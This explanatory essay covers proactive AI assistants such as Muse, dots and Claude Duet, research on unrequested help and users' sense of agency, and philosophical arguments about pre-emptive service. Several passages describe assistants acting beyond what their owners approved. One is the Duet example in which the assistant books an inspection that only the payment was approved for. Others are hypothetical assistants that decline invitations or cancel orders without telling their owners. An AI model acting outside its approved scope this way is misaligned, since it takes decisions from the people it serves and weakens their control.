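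The models in these studies are one or two years old, and they answered questionnaires rather than monitoring anyone's email. A late-2026 assistant with a year of grocery orders should be far better at predicting next week's coffee order, because people mostly repeat those purchases. An reports high accuracy for systems that use a wearable camera to work out what someone is trying to do at the moment. Recognizing that a man is looking for a jar lid is a different task from predicting whether he will accept a job in another town, a decision for which he has left almost no record of similar choices. Better models cannot close the whole gap between predictions and choices, because people sometimes change their minds.

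With the oat-milk values, an assistant that was right 69% of the time should ask before acting, but if the design included the undo button, it should act without asking.

Once a computer acts on its predictions, its success rate becomes harder to measure. Suppose an assistant orders oat milk and its owner keeps it. She may have wanted it, or she may have thought returning it wasn't worth the trouble. If the assistant counts every unreturned carton as a correct prediction, it will grow more confident either way. Its developers could check by sometimes holding back the order and seeing whether she buys the milk herself, but on those occasions she wouldn't get the service she is paying for.

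### The assistants of autumn 2026

Several companies now sell assistants that go through these steps with people's real inboxes and bank cards. The companies call these assistants "proactive". Zargham and colleagues complain that people use the word both for simple reminders and for systems that anticipate a person's goals and act on them.

In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger M. G. Siegler (2026) says that Instinct, a start-up founded by Noah Shinn, helped set off the current wave. He credits it with messaging users from the start about what it could do for them. Siegler thinks this solves a real problem, because people who can ask for anything often can't think of anything to ask for. Messaging users about the service's features shows initiative, but it need not involve anticipating anything about them.

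Meta released Muse in the United States in September 2026 for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Most of its features are free. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), dated 7 December, announces Muse's launch in the European Union. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people had used it by late October, according to a headline Fortune ran beside Shao (2026), *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet*.

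Muse comes close to the household assistant. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) notes that it can order groceries online. Meta says it can also turn a recipe video that someone has saved on Instagram into a shopping list. It can suggest a menu for a dinner party and recall the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. It makes suggestions unprompted and keeps working after the user closes the app, but it checks with the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email or buying something. A second program, Sentinel, runs separately on the same virtual machine and must approve anything Muse does that reaches the internet. The ABC News article also describes experts' worries about privacy. Meta promises not to share people's conversations with its advertising systems.

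OpenAI tells new users that its dots begin with what ChatGPT has already remembered, so they start out knowing more about some users than a new assistant usually would. They can also connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. At the launch on 29 September, users gave a dot a goal to work on (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*). But dots also notice things nobody has set as a goal. In one of OpenAI's newer examples, a dot spots an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal.

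At first only subscribers to the more expensive plans could have a dot. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman explained the restriction partly by the amount of computing dots need. The computing needed for constant attention is therefore a practical limit on anticipation, as well as an item in An's list of costs. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, including the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, for users aged 18 and over. Ortiz, who had been sceptical of agents, set up a dot on a whim and gave it no further instructions. It began to send her notifications about things it had noticed, and she found them amazing. This is one reporter's experience, and an article about a dot that noticed nothing useful would have been less likely to appear.

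Anthropic opened a research preview of its assistant, Claude Duet, on 21 October, with a waiting list for American subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. Duet sends a short summary each morning of the most important items in the user's connected apps and watches those apps during the day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes it as built to judge which matters need the user's attention, which can wait and when it should ask before acting. This resembles Horvitz's choice between acting, asking and staying silent, although Anthropic refers to the model's judgement, not calculated probabilities. Another program, a classifier, approves Duet's actions and guards against steps the user didn't ask for.

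Muse, dots and Duet require permission at roughly the same point. They read, watch and prepare without a request for each task, but normally wait for approval before they spend money. Horvitz's rule explains why. An unwanted draft does little harm, so an assistant can write one on a weak guess, but an unwanted payment does enough harm to justify asking first. A single errand can therefore occupy two rungs on the ladder of initiative, because the assistant prepares unasked but takes the last step only after the user approves.

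The scope of an errand is not always obvious, though. In the sample conversation in Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, the owner of a chain of cafés is about to open a branch in Chicago. Duet has already filled in the county's health permit form and asks the owner to approve the $640 fee. Once the owner has paid, Duet reports that it has also asked the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November. The rule would favour making this request, because the owner very probably wants the inspection and a request for a date is easy to change, but the printed conversation shows the owner approving only the payment.

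Users can change how much a computer does without asking them. Siegler reports that many early adopters already let their agents complete certain tasks in the background, and he expects this to become common for tasks that people have come to trust them with. He also warns that people will switch off assistants that interrupt too often or reveal too plainly how much they know.

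## Should a computer wait for orders or act first?

People argued about how much initiative a computer should take long before software could take much of it well. In 1997 two computer scientists debated the question at two conferences, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) prints excerpts. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, wanted better displays through which people would control the computer themselves. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted software that would learn a person's habits and start work without an order.

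### Shneiderman and Maes

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces that show people the things they are working on and let them act by pointing. Each action is small, quick and reversible, and the screen responds within a tenth of a second. One of his examples was FilmFinder, which plotted films as dots by year and popularity. Moving a slider removed the films that were too long, and once fewer than 25 dots remained, their titles appeared. People could see which films there were and choose one without telling the program what they liked.

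Shneiderman's best argument for such displays was that people notice things nobody thought to look for. His group had plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders to see how long officials took to decide on a treatment plan. Some of the dots formed odd lines, which the researchers took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found young people from one county whom police had brought in for drug possession on the same day. Shneiderman thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything people can see in a display.

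Shneiderman also cared about responsibility. People who can predict what their actions will do can answer for the results. He worried that talk of intelligent agents encourages people to blame the computer when the real cause of a failure is a programmer or an operator. During the second debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Someone else was taking pictures with it at the time, and almost all of them came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed the photographer, himself for not explaining the camera, and perhaps the manufacturer, but not the camera itself.

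Maes replied that the world had changed since designers invented this style of interface. Twenty years earlier, everything on a computer was where its user had put it. The Web was vast, disorderly and different every day, and many of the people using it couldn't program a video recorder. Users also had more and more to keep track of, and people with too much to do have to delegate, however good the interface is. Maes said she would want someone else to fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for fixing it.

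The comparison with a mechanic is a good argument for delegating but a weaker one for letting a computer act first, because the driver takes the car to the garage and says what is wrong with it. Kasbah, a marketplace that was one of Maes's own examples, worked the same way. Someone selling a second-hand CD could tell the agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and hold out for most of two months. The agent haggled, but its owner had decided to sell and set the limits.

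Maes's better argument for initiative was that people can't ask for things they don't know about. Letizia, another program from her laboratory, read ahead on the Web while its user browsed. If someone often looked at pages about scuba diving, Letizia would point out that a nearby link led to more of them. A bad suggestion did little harm, and Maes said she had chosen such uses because agents that were always right would be very hard to make.

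Both made concessions. Maes had written in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation". On stage she called the two approaches complementary and said that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He accepted software that adapts out of sight, as an engine does when the driver presses the pedal, provided the driver can still predict what the car will do. But a grocery order does not stay out of sight, because it takes money from the owner's account and leaves a bag of coffee on her doorstep.

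Shneiderman doubted that a computer could work out what people intended or do much with a vague request, but language models now do both fairly well. His point about responsibility has held up better because it doesn't depend on how accurate the machine is. If an assistant correctly predicts that its owner would accept a wedding invitation and accepts it for her, she has still made a promise she knows nothing about. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents and saw no special difficulty in it. That is easier to accept for someone selling a CD through Kasbah, who set the lowest price, than for someone whose assistant came up with the errand itself.

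### Lanier's charge

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, saw a worse problem with agents than unpredictability. In *Agents of Alienation*, he argued that people make an agent look clever by making themselves simpler.

Lanier described this as a series of steps. A person defers to a program because it is supposed to be smart. She begins to think of it as like a person, and then of herself as like a computer. She limits herself to the categories the software can represent, without noticing the loss. If the software also keeps a model of her, she starts to behave in ways that fit it. He said that anyone could see this in owners of the Newton, Apple's early handheld computer, who contorted themselves to take down simple notes. In *My Problem with Agents*, he compared it with the way people already arrange their lives to suit the crude databases that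 calculate credit ratings.

Suppose the household assistant guesses its owner's dinners correctly 60% of the time in January and 90% in December. It may have learned her tastes, or she may have given up the odd purchases it used to get wrong, because leaving a lasagne in the basket is easier than taking it out. Either would raise its success rate. To find out which had happened, its developers could check whether the variety of her shopping had fallen more than that of similar people without an assistant. Lanier had no such figures and relied on what he had seen of computer users.

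Maes replied briefly in the debate. She took Lanier's objection to be that agents make people dumb, and agreed that this was partly true. Someone who never fixes her car never learns how, she argued, but she can call a mechanic and spend the time learning something else. Her reply addresses the loss of skills, but not Lanier's fear that people's desires would change until they wanted only what suited their agents.

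The obvious remedy is to let people see and edit what the software believes about them. Lanier said this would satisfy him, but that the software would no longer be an agent, because its user would have taken responsibility for understanding it. Maes also recommended this remedy, and Shneiderman praised her for it but complained that few builders of agents followed her advice. On this point the three disagreed mainly about what to call such software. Modern language models also weaken Lanier's argument a little, because they can read ordinary sentences, so people no longer have to fit themselves into a database's categories. But an editable profile helps only the people who open it, and neither change removes the temptation to keep whatever the software delivers.

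### When help comes unasked

At the end of the debate, Shneiderman begged his colleagues to study real users doing real tasks. In much of the research since then, people have only imagined the task. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 full-time American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help, and others that help had arrived unasked. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated how much the helper threatened their sense of their own competence, and how willing they would be to accept the help.

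In a second experiment, 571 workers read about an AI built into their presentation software. The AI either helped when asked, offered to help and waited for an answer, or sent a finished draft without asking. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

| Helper | How the help came | Threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | On request | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague | Unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
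| ChatGPT | On request | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT | Unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| AI in the software | On request | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| AI in the software | Offered, then waited | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| AI in the software | Sent a draft unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unrequested help was more threatening in every comparison, but the difference was three times as large for the colleague as for ChatGPT. Much of the problem may therefore lie in unrequested help rather than in machines. As the last two rows show, an AI that asked first was no less threatening than one that went ahead, and the small difference between them was not statistically significant.

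The comparison was not quite fair to the AI that offered help, though, because it also told people to upload their data, while the other AI had already done the work. The second AI only attached a draft that people could ignore, so the experiment did not test one that spends money or sends messages in someone's name. The task was also a client presentation, on which people expect to be judged, and Harari and Amir warn that the threat may be smaller for routine work. Few people take pride in remembering the coffee, though they may take pride in how they answer a friend who has just lost a parent.

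Other people may be watching, too. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people four videos of a team meeting in which a loudspeaker called TAI gave advice from the table in front of the team's leader. The advice was good in two videos and poor in two. In one video of each pair, TAI waited until someone called on it, and in the other it kept joining in. Half of the participants were supervisors in real life and answered as if they were the leader. The other half answered as if they were members of the team.

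When TAI gave good advice without being asked, the leader seemed to have less freedom to make his own decisions. Supervisors rated that freedom at 3.71 out of 5 when TAI waited to be asked and 2.44 when it didn't, and team members saw almost the same drop. When the advice was poor, waiting made little difference (3.76 versus 3.73). A plausible explanation is that good advice does the leader's job for him in front of his staff, whereas poor advice still leaves him something to decide. Supervisors thought the leader would feel most capable when TAI was competent and spoke only when asked.

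If this holds outside the videos, making an assistant cleverer without making it interrupt less could leave people feeling worse about their work. But the study was small, and its proactive machine repeatedly interrupted a meeting in public. The finding may not apply to help that embarrasses nobody, such as an assistant finding a cheaper train overnight.

People were much happier with a computer taking the initiative when they had set it up themselves. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Cornell and Google DeepMind gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor for a week to write whatever they liked, from technical documents to fiction. The participants also created AI "partners", each with a role and a description of when it should offer help. One was meant to suggest a more professional phrase when the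 language became too casual. Each time the writer paused, finished a sentence or selected text, depending on the partner's settings, a language model judged whether any partner had something useful to add.

The writers ignored 58% of the partners' 1,100 interventions, read 20% for ideas, and responded to the other 22% by asking the partner to write or change the text. They ignored 64% of the interventions that followed a pause, but only 35% of those that came after they had selected text. Someone who stops typing may be stuck, or may be thinking hard and want to be left alone.

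Participants ignored most of the help and said it was easy to ignore, but they rated it 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timing. A partner first appeared as a small tag beside the page, which faded after 15 seconds if nobody clicked on it. Its suggestions were phrased as questions, which one writer said made her feel that she still had everything under control. Another pointed out that a question is no use to someone who doesn't know enough to answer it. Some writers were wary of the button that made a partner do the writing. One thought people would click it every time and that it might be better not to always offer it.

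Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group, and all their volunteers already used AI for writing at least once a week, so the high ratings are weak evidence about people in general. The contrast with the imagined presentation is still suggestive. ChatGPT and Taylor stepped in uninvited, whereas the writers had appointed their partners and told them what to look for, even though they didn't request each suggestion. A household could similarly give a computer a standing instruction, such as to keep coffee in the cupboard and never spend more than £15 on it. That would be close to what Maes's CD seller did. However, an unwanted delivery would not disappear by itself, as the writers' unwanted suggestions did after 15 seconds.

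### Measuring the feeling of control

The writer who felt that everything was under control was describing what psychologists call the sense of agency, the feeling that you are causing an action and its effects. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people, but they may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Many experimenters therefore use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people do something on purpose and it has an effect a moment later, the gap usually feels shorter than it was.

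*I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) explains how to measure this. A person watches a small clock whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds, presses a button when she likes, and hears a beep 250 milliseconds later. She then reports where the hand was when she pressed the button or, in other trials, when she heard the beep. She also does trials with only a press or only a beep, so that the researchers can subtract her ordinary errors in reading the clock. In the first experiment, the press felt about 7 milliseconds later than it was and the beep 36 milliseconds earlier. The 250-millisecond gap therefore felt like about 207, and the 43-millisecond difference is called binding. When participants set off the beep by tapping their own arm, binding rose to 109 milliseconds.

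People can't watch the clock when they have to look at something else, so Coyle and colleagues asked participants in their experiment on assisted pointing to estimate the gap. Twenty-four people used a mouse to hit whichever of two targets they liked, and then heard a beep. The computer worked out which target they were heading for and pulled the pointer towards it, with the assistance set to none, mild, medium or high. At the highest setting, the pointer carried on to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

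With no help, people underestimated the gap by an average of 17 milliseconds, and with mild help by 16. With medium help they overestimated it by 10, and with high help by 5. The researchers concluded that a computer can help up to a point without weakening people's sense of agency, but that more help than that weakens it. Participants' comments suggest that they noticed even the mild help, so they could apparently know the computer was helping and still feel that the action was theirs.

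The evidence for a sharp drop is thin. The overall difference between the four levels only just reached statistical significance, and the threshold might come earlier or later with other tasks. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, a study from the same year, found no sharp drop. People's estimates of the gap grew gradually as a machine took over more of the work, in line with how much control they had and how much they said they felt.

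Researchers also disagree about whether binding measures agency at all. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* points to experiments in which the gap shrank just as much when nobody had intended the action. People may simply perceive a cause and its effect as close together, whoever is responsible. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) had people press a button jointly with a partner, through devices that let each feel the other's force. People who reported a stronger sense of agency also showed more binding when the partner was human, but the researchers found no comparable link when the partner was a computer. This makes it harder to justify using binding to judge assistants.

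### Feeling in control and being in control

In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) asked twelve participants to tap a target on a touchscreen as soon as it appeared. Electrodes on the forearm could make the ring finger tap, and the researchers varied when this happened. After each tap, participants rated whether they had done it themselves, from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

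When the current came at the same moment as the target, the finger tapped long before anyone could have reacted, and the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, the average rating was 6.81, but the stimulation did not make anyone faster. The useful timings were in between. The rating averaged 5.13 when the stimulation made a tap up to 80 milliseconds earlier than the person's normal reaction, but only 1.89 when it made the tap 160 milliseconds earlier.

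To gain those 80 milliseconds, the researchers sent the current 160 milliseconds after the target appeared. A typical participant would have touched the screen at 280 milliseconds, and the current took about 40 milliseconds to produce a tap (280 − 80 − 40 = 160). In a second study with 12 new people, this timing produced taps that were faster than voluntary ones and felt much more like the person's own than taps the machine had triggered immediately. These taps still felt less like the person's own than unaided ones, so 80 milliseconds was a compromise.

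In some trials the same 12 people relaxed and let the machine move the finger, with the current timed as before. Their taps were about as fast as when they tried to tap, which suggests that the machine produced the speed in both cases. But their average rating in these trials was only 1.1. People took credit for the machine's movement only when they had been about to make the same one. One participant said that when he gave a 7, he had not noticed the stimulation at all.

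Participants in this task had only one thing to do, and they had agreed to do it. The researchers deliberately left out choices because people tend to invent reasons afterwards for things they did not choose. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *Myo Action* that earlier muscle stimulation could not preserve the sense of agency when people had to decide whether to move. Their own device adds current only after it detects the first electrical signs that a muscle is starting to contract. It speeds up a movement the person has begun, and it preserved people's sense of agency in trials where they sometimes had to hold still. A grocery assistant is similar if it fills in the address after its owner has chosen the coffee, but not if it chooses the coffee itself.

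In a much older story, a machine acted on the brain's signals before its user had pressed anything. In the early 1960s, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter is said to have invited patients with electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, to look through slides at their own pace by pressing a button. The button was a dummy, and the signal from the electrodes advanced the projector instead. The patients were reportedly startled because the slide seemed to change just as they were about to press the button but before they had decided to, and they worried that pressing it would skip the next slide.

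The story is known mainly from *Consciousness Explained* (1991), in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett cites a talk that Walter gave in Oxford in 1963. Walter appears never to have published the experiment, so nobody can check how many patients took part, how early the slides moved or what the patients said. If the experiment happened as Dennett tells it, Kasahara and colleagues' results suggest that the slides may have changed too early to feel like the patients' own doing. Brain activity that prepares a movement can begin several hundred milliseconds before the movement itself.

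The patients' own brains would have been moving the slides, yet the patients felt that the projector was ahead of them. With the muscle stimulator, a machine moved people's fingers and some of them felt that they had done it. So a person's feeling of control can be wrong in either direction. Roughly, a person controls something if a different decision would have changed what happened and she can stop it when she changes her mind. By that standard, Walter's patients also lacked actual control, since a patient who began to press and then changed his mind might have found that the slide had already moved. Someone who has forgotten a monthly coffee order she set up years ago doesn't feel that she is doing anything when the bag arrives, but she is still in control because she can cancel the order.

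The friendly questions and small fading tags that reassured writers in the DeepMind trial came with real control, because nothing entered the document unless the writers asked for it. Another company could copy those features without copying that rule. Its assistant might ask "Shall we try oat milk this week?" after the order had already gone through, and customers might well say in a survey that they felt in charge. A better test of whether they were would be to answer no and check whether the milk still arrived.

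## Is a person still free if every wish is met before it is expressed?

An owner can test a fallible assistant by saying no and checking whether the milk still arrives, but the test doesn't work on an assistant that is never wrong, because it orders milk only when she would have said yes. No real household assistant predicts its owner perfectly, never tries to change what she wants, and works for her alone rather than for a shop. Imagining one rules out mistakes and manipulation, so the only remaining objection is that it acts before she asks. If she would have chosen all these things anyway, it isn't obvious what she loses by getting them sooner.

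### Between wanting and deciding

The case against pre-emption has four steps:

1. A desire is not yet a decision.
2. People often have desires that conflict, and some of these conflicts are about what sort of person to be.
3. By deciding, a person settles which desire she stands behind.
4. A machine that acts before she decides takes that step away from her, even if it delivers exactly what she would have chosen.

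The argument depends mostly on the third step. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) argued that people differ from other animals because they have second-order desires, which are desires to have, or not to have, other desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act, and "second-order volition" for a person's desire that a particular desire be her will.

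Frankfurt's own examples are drug addicts, but the same distinction applies to smokers. A smoker might want a cigarette but also want not to smoke, and want the second desire to win. If she lights up, she does something she wants to do, but her will is not free in Frankfurt's sense because it isn't the will she wants to have. Another smoker might have the same two desires and not care which wins. Frankfurt calls someone like this a wanton. The two smokers could buy the same cigarettes all year, so their receipts would not show this difference.

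Suppose the first smoker has a perfect assistant. It correctly predicts that she will give in at nine on Friday evening and walk to the shop, so it has a packet on her doorstep by half past eight. Without the delivery, she would have spent that half hour arguing with herself, and she would have taken a side in that argument even though she would have lost it.

A defender of the assistant could answer that the user chose which desire to side with long before Friday. Frankfurt does not ask people to deliberate every time they act, and he allows that some people are kind, as they want to be, without forethought or effort. His account therefore gives no reason to object to every unrequested delivery. If a man likes coffee and has never wished that he didn't, he has no conflict to settle. Meeting a wish before it is expressed takes something from people mainly when they are divided or have not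 yet worked out where they stand.

Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who could not stop if he tried but is delighted with his addiction. Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, because he acts on a desire he is glad to act on. If Frankfurt is right, a person can act freely with no alternative open to her, so critics of pre-emption cannot simply complain that the assistant leaves its owner none. They can still point out that the addict takes the drug himself, while a woman who finds a parcel her assistant ordered unasked hasn't done anything.

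Suppose instead that the assistant foresees that the smoker will decide on Sunday to give up, and cancels her regular order on Saturday. Soon she has no cigarettes in the house, which is what she wants. But Frankfurt writes that people also feel a lack of freedom when their will matches their wishes through "only a happy chance" and not through their own doing. Her cigarettes didn't run out by chance, but she didn't bring it about either. The assistant has also acted on a decision that she may now never make. If she doesn't make it, she will have run out of cigarettes but will have no resolution to keep when someone offers her one at a party.

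### Writing part of one's own life

While Frankfurt looked at single acts, the philosopher Joseph Raz looked at whole lives. Raz calls an autonomous person "part author of his own life" (Burra, 2016, *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*). On his view, whether a life is autonomous depends partly on what it might have been and how it came to be what it is. Two women could therefore have the same job, friends and kitchen cupboards, yet only one might have lived autonomously. If Raz is right, we can't defend the assistant by saying that the woman who uses it would have ended up with the same things without it.

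Raz sets three conditions for autonomy: mental abilities such as the ability to plan, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Some of the options must have lasting effects, like the choice of friends or a career, and others should be trivial, like when to comb one's hair. In two of Raz's illustrations, recounted by Burra, the Man in the Pit can choose only among trivial things, and the Hounded Woman can think of nothing except staying alive. An assistant that arranged its owner's career and friendships and left her only choices like which jam to eat would put her in the same position as the Man in the Pit, though she would live more comfortably. If it chose only the jam, it would do her much less harm, and perhaps none.

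A woman whose assistant meets her wishes before she expresses them can still send things back, so she might seem to have as many options as ever. But Raz thinks the capacity for autonomy is valuable only because using it is valuable. If she could have overruled her assistant on any day for thirty years and never did, she has kept the capacity but hardly used it. Still, being part author of a life is a modest standard. Raz writes of people shaping their lives through successive decisions, but this doesn't commit him to any particular number of them, and he would hardly have insisted that she choose her own household supplies.

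If a shop undercharges a user by £20 and her assistant, knowing that she would pay it back, does so before she sees the receipt, she loses the chance to keep money that isn't hers. For Raz, losing an option to do wrong takes nothing important from a person's autonomy. Wall disagrees, arguing in *Autonomy and Options* that at least some people need access to options that are immoral in some respects. One reason to side with Wall is that the user has also lost a chance to be honest. After enough of these silent repayments, neither she nor anyone else would have much evidence of whether she is honest.

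### Doing things and having them done

Robert Nozick raised a similar worry in *The Experience Machine* (1974), where he imagined a machine that gives a person floating in a tank whatever experiences they like. He thought most of us would refuse to use it because we want to do certain things, not only have the experience of doing them, and because we want to be a certain sort of person. He thought that if someone had been in the tank for a long time, there would be no answer to whether they were brave or kind.

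People seem to share his reluctance. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* reports a study by Weijers (2014) in which 84% of participants were averse to plugging in. But they may have been reluctant for other reasons, such as distrust of the machine or attachment to the lives they already had. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine instead that they had been in such a machine all along, and many said they would stay. If people tend to prefer whichever life they are used to, a refusal to plug in is weaker evidence that they care about really doing things.

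The tank is also an imperfect comparison for the assistant, which supplies real coffee and real holidays. Nozick then imagined a closer comparison, a "result machine" that would produce in the world any result a person would have produced. It did not satisfy him either, because it would live people's lives for them.

Whether that is a loss depends on the task. Nozick asks why we want to do activities rather than merely experience them, but there are many we want neither to do nor to experience. Hardly anyone wants to renew their own car insurance, for example. But when a friend's father dies, a letter is valuable to the friend largely because someone sat down and wrote it. If an assistant sends the exact words its owner would have written, the friend still hasn't heard from the owner. The same is true of apologies and promises, and of climbing a mountain, as the climbers in Banks's novel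 know. Better prediction couldn't help in these cases, because doing the thing yourself is part of the result. This is a stronger argument against pre-emption than the one from the tank, because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about a bizarre machine.

Staying in control of the letter would not be enough to make it hers, because she could read a draft, approve it and press send without having written it. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on how people relate to AI, lists risks to identity and authorship separately from risks to agency and autonomy, and the letter shows how a person can lose authorship while keeping control.

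### Predictions that nobody can answer

In the legal version of the argument, a government or a company makes a prediction about a person, who may never hear of it. Kerr's *Prediction, Presumption, Preemption*, a chapter in a volume co-edited by Mireille Hildebrandt, begins with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought of legal advice as prediction. A lawyer predicts what the courts will do, and the client then decides how to act.

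Kerr later adapted the chapter with Jessica Earle, and they sorted predictions by purpose. The lawyer's prediction is "consequential" because it tells a person the likely results of her own actions. A bookshop's guess about what she would like to read is "preferential". They call a prediction "preemptive" when somebody uses it to limit what another person can do next. A state might put people on a no-fly list because software predicts that they are dangerous, or a lender might reject an applicant partly because he has no financially secure friends on Facebook. Their definition is narrower than the sense of pre-emption used here. They would attribute an unrequested bag of coffee to a preferential prediction, a kind that worried them less.

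Kerr and Earle object that when a prediction quietly closes off someone's future, that person has no chance to reply. Courts, by contrast, presume people innocent until the evidence has been tested in front of them and with their participation. Kerr and Earle therefore want people to be able to examine and contest such predictions. They argue from legal principles and a handful of examples, and don't estimate how often such systems have done harm.

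Even when a prediction about someone is always right, hearing it can change what she does. Suppose the assistant predicts that its owner will be too tired for a dinner on the 14th, and declines the invitation for her. Left alone, she would have declined. But if someone had told her "You'll be too tired, you always are", she might have gone to prove them wrong. The assistant's prediction was right about what she would do without hearing it. By declining without telling her, the assistant removes her chance to respond to the prediction, and meanwhile her hosts have invited somebody else. Holmes's lawyer does better by telling the client the prediction before anything happens.

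### In defence of being served

People often anticipate each other's wishes, and we usually think well of them for it. In *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, Sunstein (2012) points out that spouses and close friends choose restaurants, holidays and even topics of conversation for each other, assuming the other person will want what they have wanted before. The other person can always object. A husband who makes his wife's tea the way she likes it, without asking, hasn't reduced her freedom, and neither has a butler who does the same. It would be hard to fault a computer assistant for doing this more reliably.

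Choosing also takes time and attention. Sunstein writes that people would have time for little else if they had to make an active choice everywhere that a default now serves them. His *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) adds that many people would rather leave decisions about their health or retirement plans to an institution they trust, and that some would pay for this. They may know that they lack information or that their own judgement is biased. Declining to choose is then itself a choice, and forcing these people to decide for the sake of their autonomy is paternalistic because it overrides what they want.

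This is a powerful defence, and the critics' own ideas support it. A woman who leaves her grocery shopping to the computer so that she can learn the cello has decided which of her desires should take up her week, much as Frankfurt would want, and is part author of her life in Raz's sense. Aristotle's masters left work to their stewards for the same reason, to free their time for other things.

In 2014, Sunstein published a survey of about 500 Americans on what he called predictive shopping. He asked them to imagine an online bookseller that knows what they will want to buy before they do, sends them those books and charges their credit card. He also asked about a home monitor that buys goods such as soap and toilet paper when they run out. In both cases, people could return anything for a refund or leave the scheme.

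| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Would you sign up for the book scheme? | 41% | 59% |
| Would you approve if the seller enrolled you without your explicit consent? | 29% | 71% |
| Would you sign up for the home monitor? | 38% | 62% |
| Would you approve if it bought goods without your explicit consent? | 31% | 69% |

The question about books fits the imaginary assistant well because people were told to assume that the prediction was right. Most still said no. Support was 12 percentage points lower for books and 7 points lower for household goods when the scheme started without consent, although saying that one would join a scheme is not quite the same as approving of it.

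Sunstein suggested that people want to choose for themselves when shopping is fun but would happily hand over dull purchases. The national survey offers little evidence for this, since support for the book scheme and the home monitor differed by only two or three points, within the survey's 4.5-point margin of error. A smaller, informal survey of university students supports the idea better. Most of the students rejected the book scheme, but 69% approved of the monitor even without consent. Respondents in both surveys were imagining services they had never used, and they might answer differently after receiving a £30 hardback they wanted but hadn't ordered.

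The comparison with friends also has limits, one of which concerns how we treat each other. P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), contrasted ordinary involvement with people with an "objective attitude", in which we see someone as a thing to manage, cure or train. If our attitude to someone is wholly objective, he wrote, we cannot reason with them, and can at most pretend to. A husband who makes the tea unasked can also quarrel with his wife about it, and she can be grateful because he meant it kindly. If he only forecast her behaviour and arranged things accordingly, she would have some reason to feel like a patient. Strawson was writing about attitudes between people, and an assistant may have no attitudes at all, so the contrast is less a criticism of machines than a reason to value a friend's anticipation more.

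The comparison also leaves out how much a perfect assistant could take over. A husband who gets his wife's tea right still leaves her career and her letters to her. Someone who lets an assistant buy the soap hasn't agreed to let it reply to a friend whose father has just died. If an assistant predicted that its owner would choose not to choose, and enrolled itself on that basis, it would take away the choice that Sunstein's defence relies on. Most of his respondents (71%) rejected that arrangement for books.

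### Keeping is not the same as choosing

The schemes in Sunstein's survey all let people send things back, and he generally defends defaults as long as people can opt out easily. But whether someone wants a thing can depend on whether she already has it. Sunstein had about 75 law students imagine a job that paid $120,000 a year with two weeks' holiday, and asked how much salary they would give up, at most, for two more weeks. Their median answer was $6,000. He told about 75 others that the law already gave them the extra weeks, and asked the least they would accept to give them up. Their median answer was $13,000.

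Students valued the same holiday more than twice as highly when they started out with it. The question was hypothetical, and the real gap may have been larger, because Sunstein left out about four first-year students who said that no sum would be enough. He gives several reasons why defaults stick, including that people put off decisions and often assume that somebody sensible recommends the default.

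The idea of a perfect prediction is hard to apply when a person's choice depends on how it is presented. Suppose the assistant's owner would not buy a £40 cheese if she saw it in a shop, but would keep it if it turned up in her fridge. The assistant knows both facts, but it still has to treat one of them as her wish, and by delivering the cheese, it picks the one that makes the delivery look right. It has replaced the question "Shall I buy this?" with "Shall I send this back?", and she might have preferred to face the first. This is not manipulation, since the assistant did nothing to her tastes.

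An assistant could avoid the problem by sending only what she would both buy and keep. That would be a sensible rule for designers, though she would get fewer pleasant surprises. The rule also shows that the question of what she would have chosen sometimes has no answer until somebody decides how she gets to choose.
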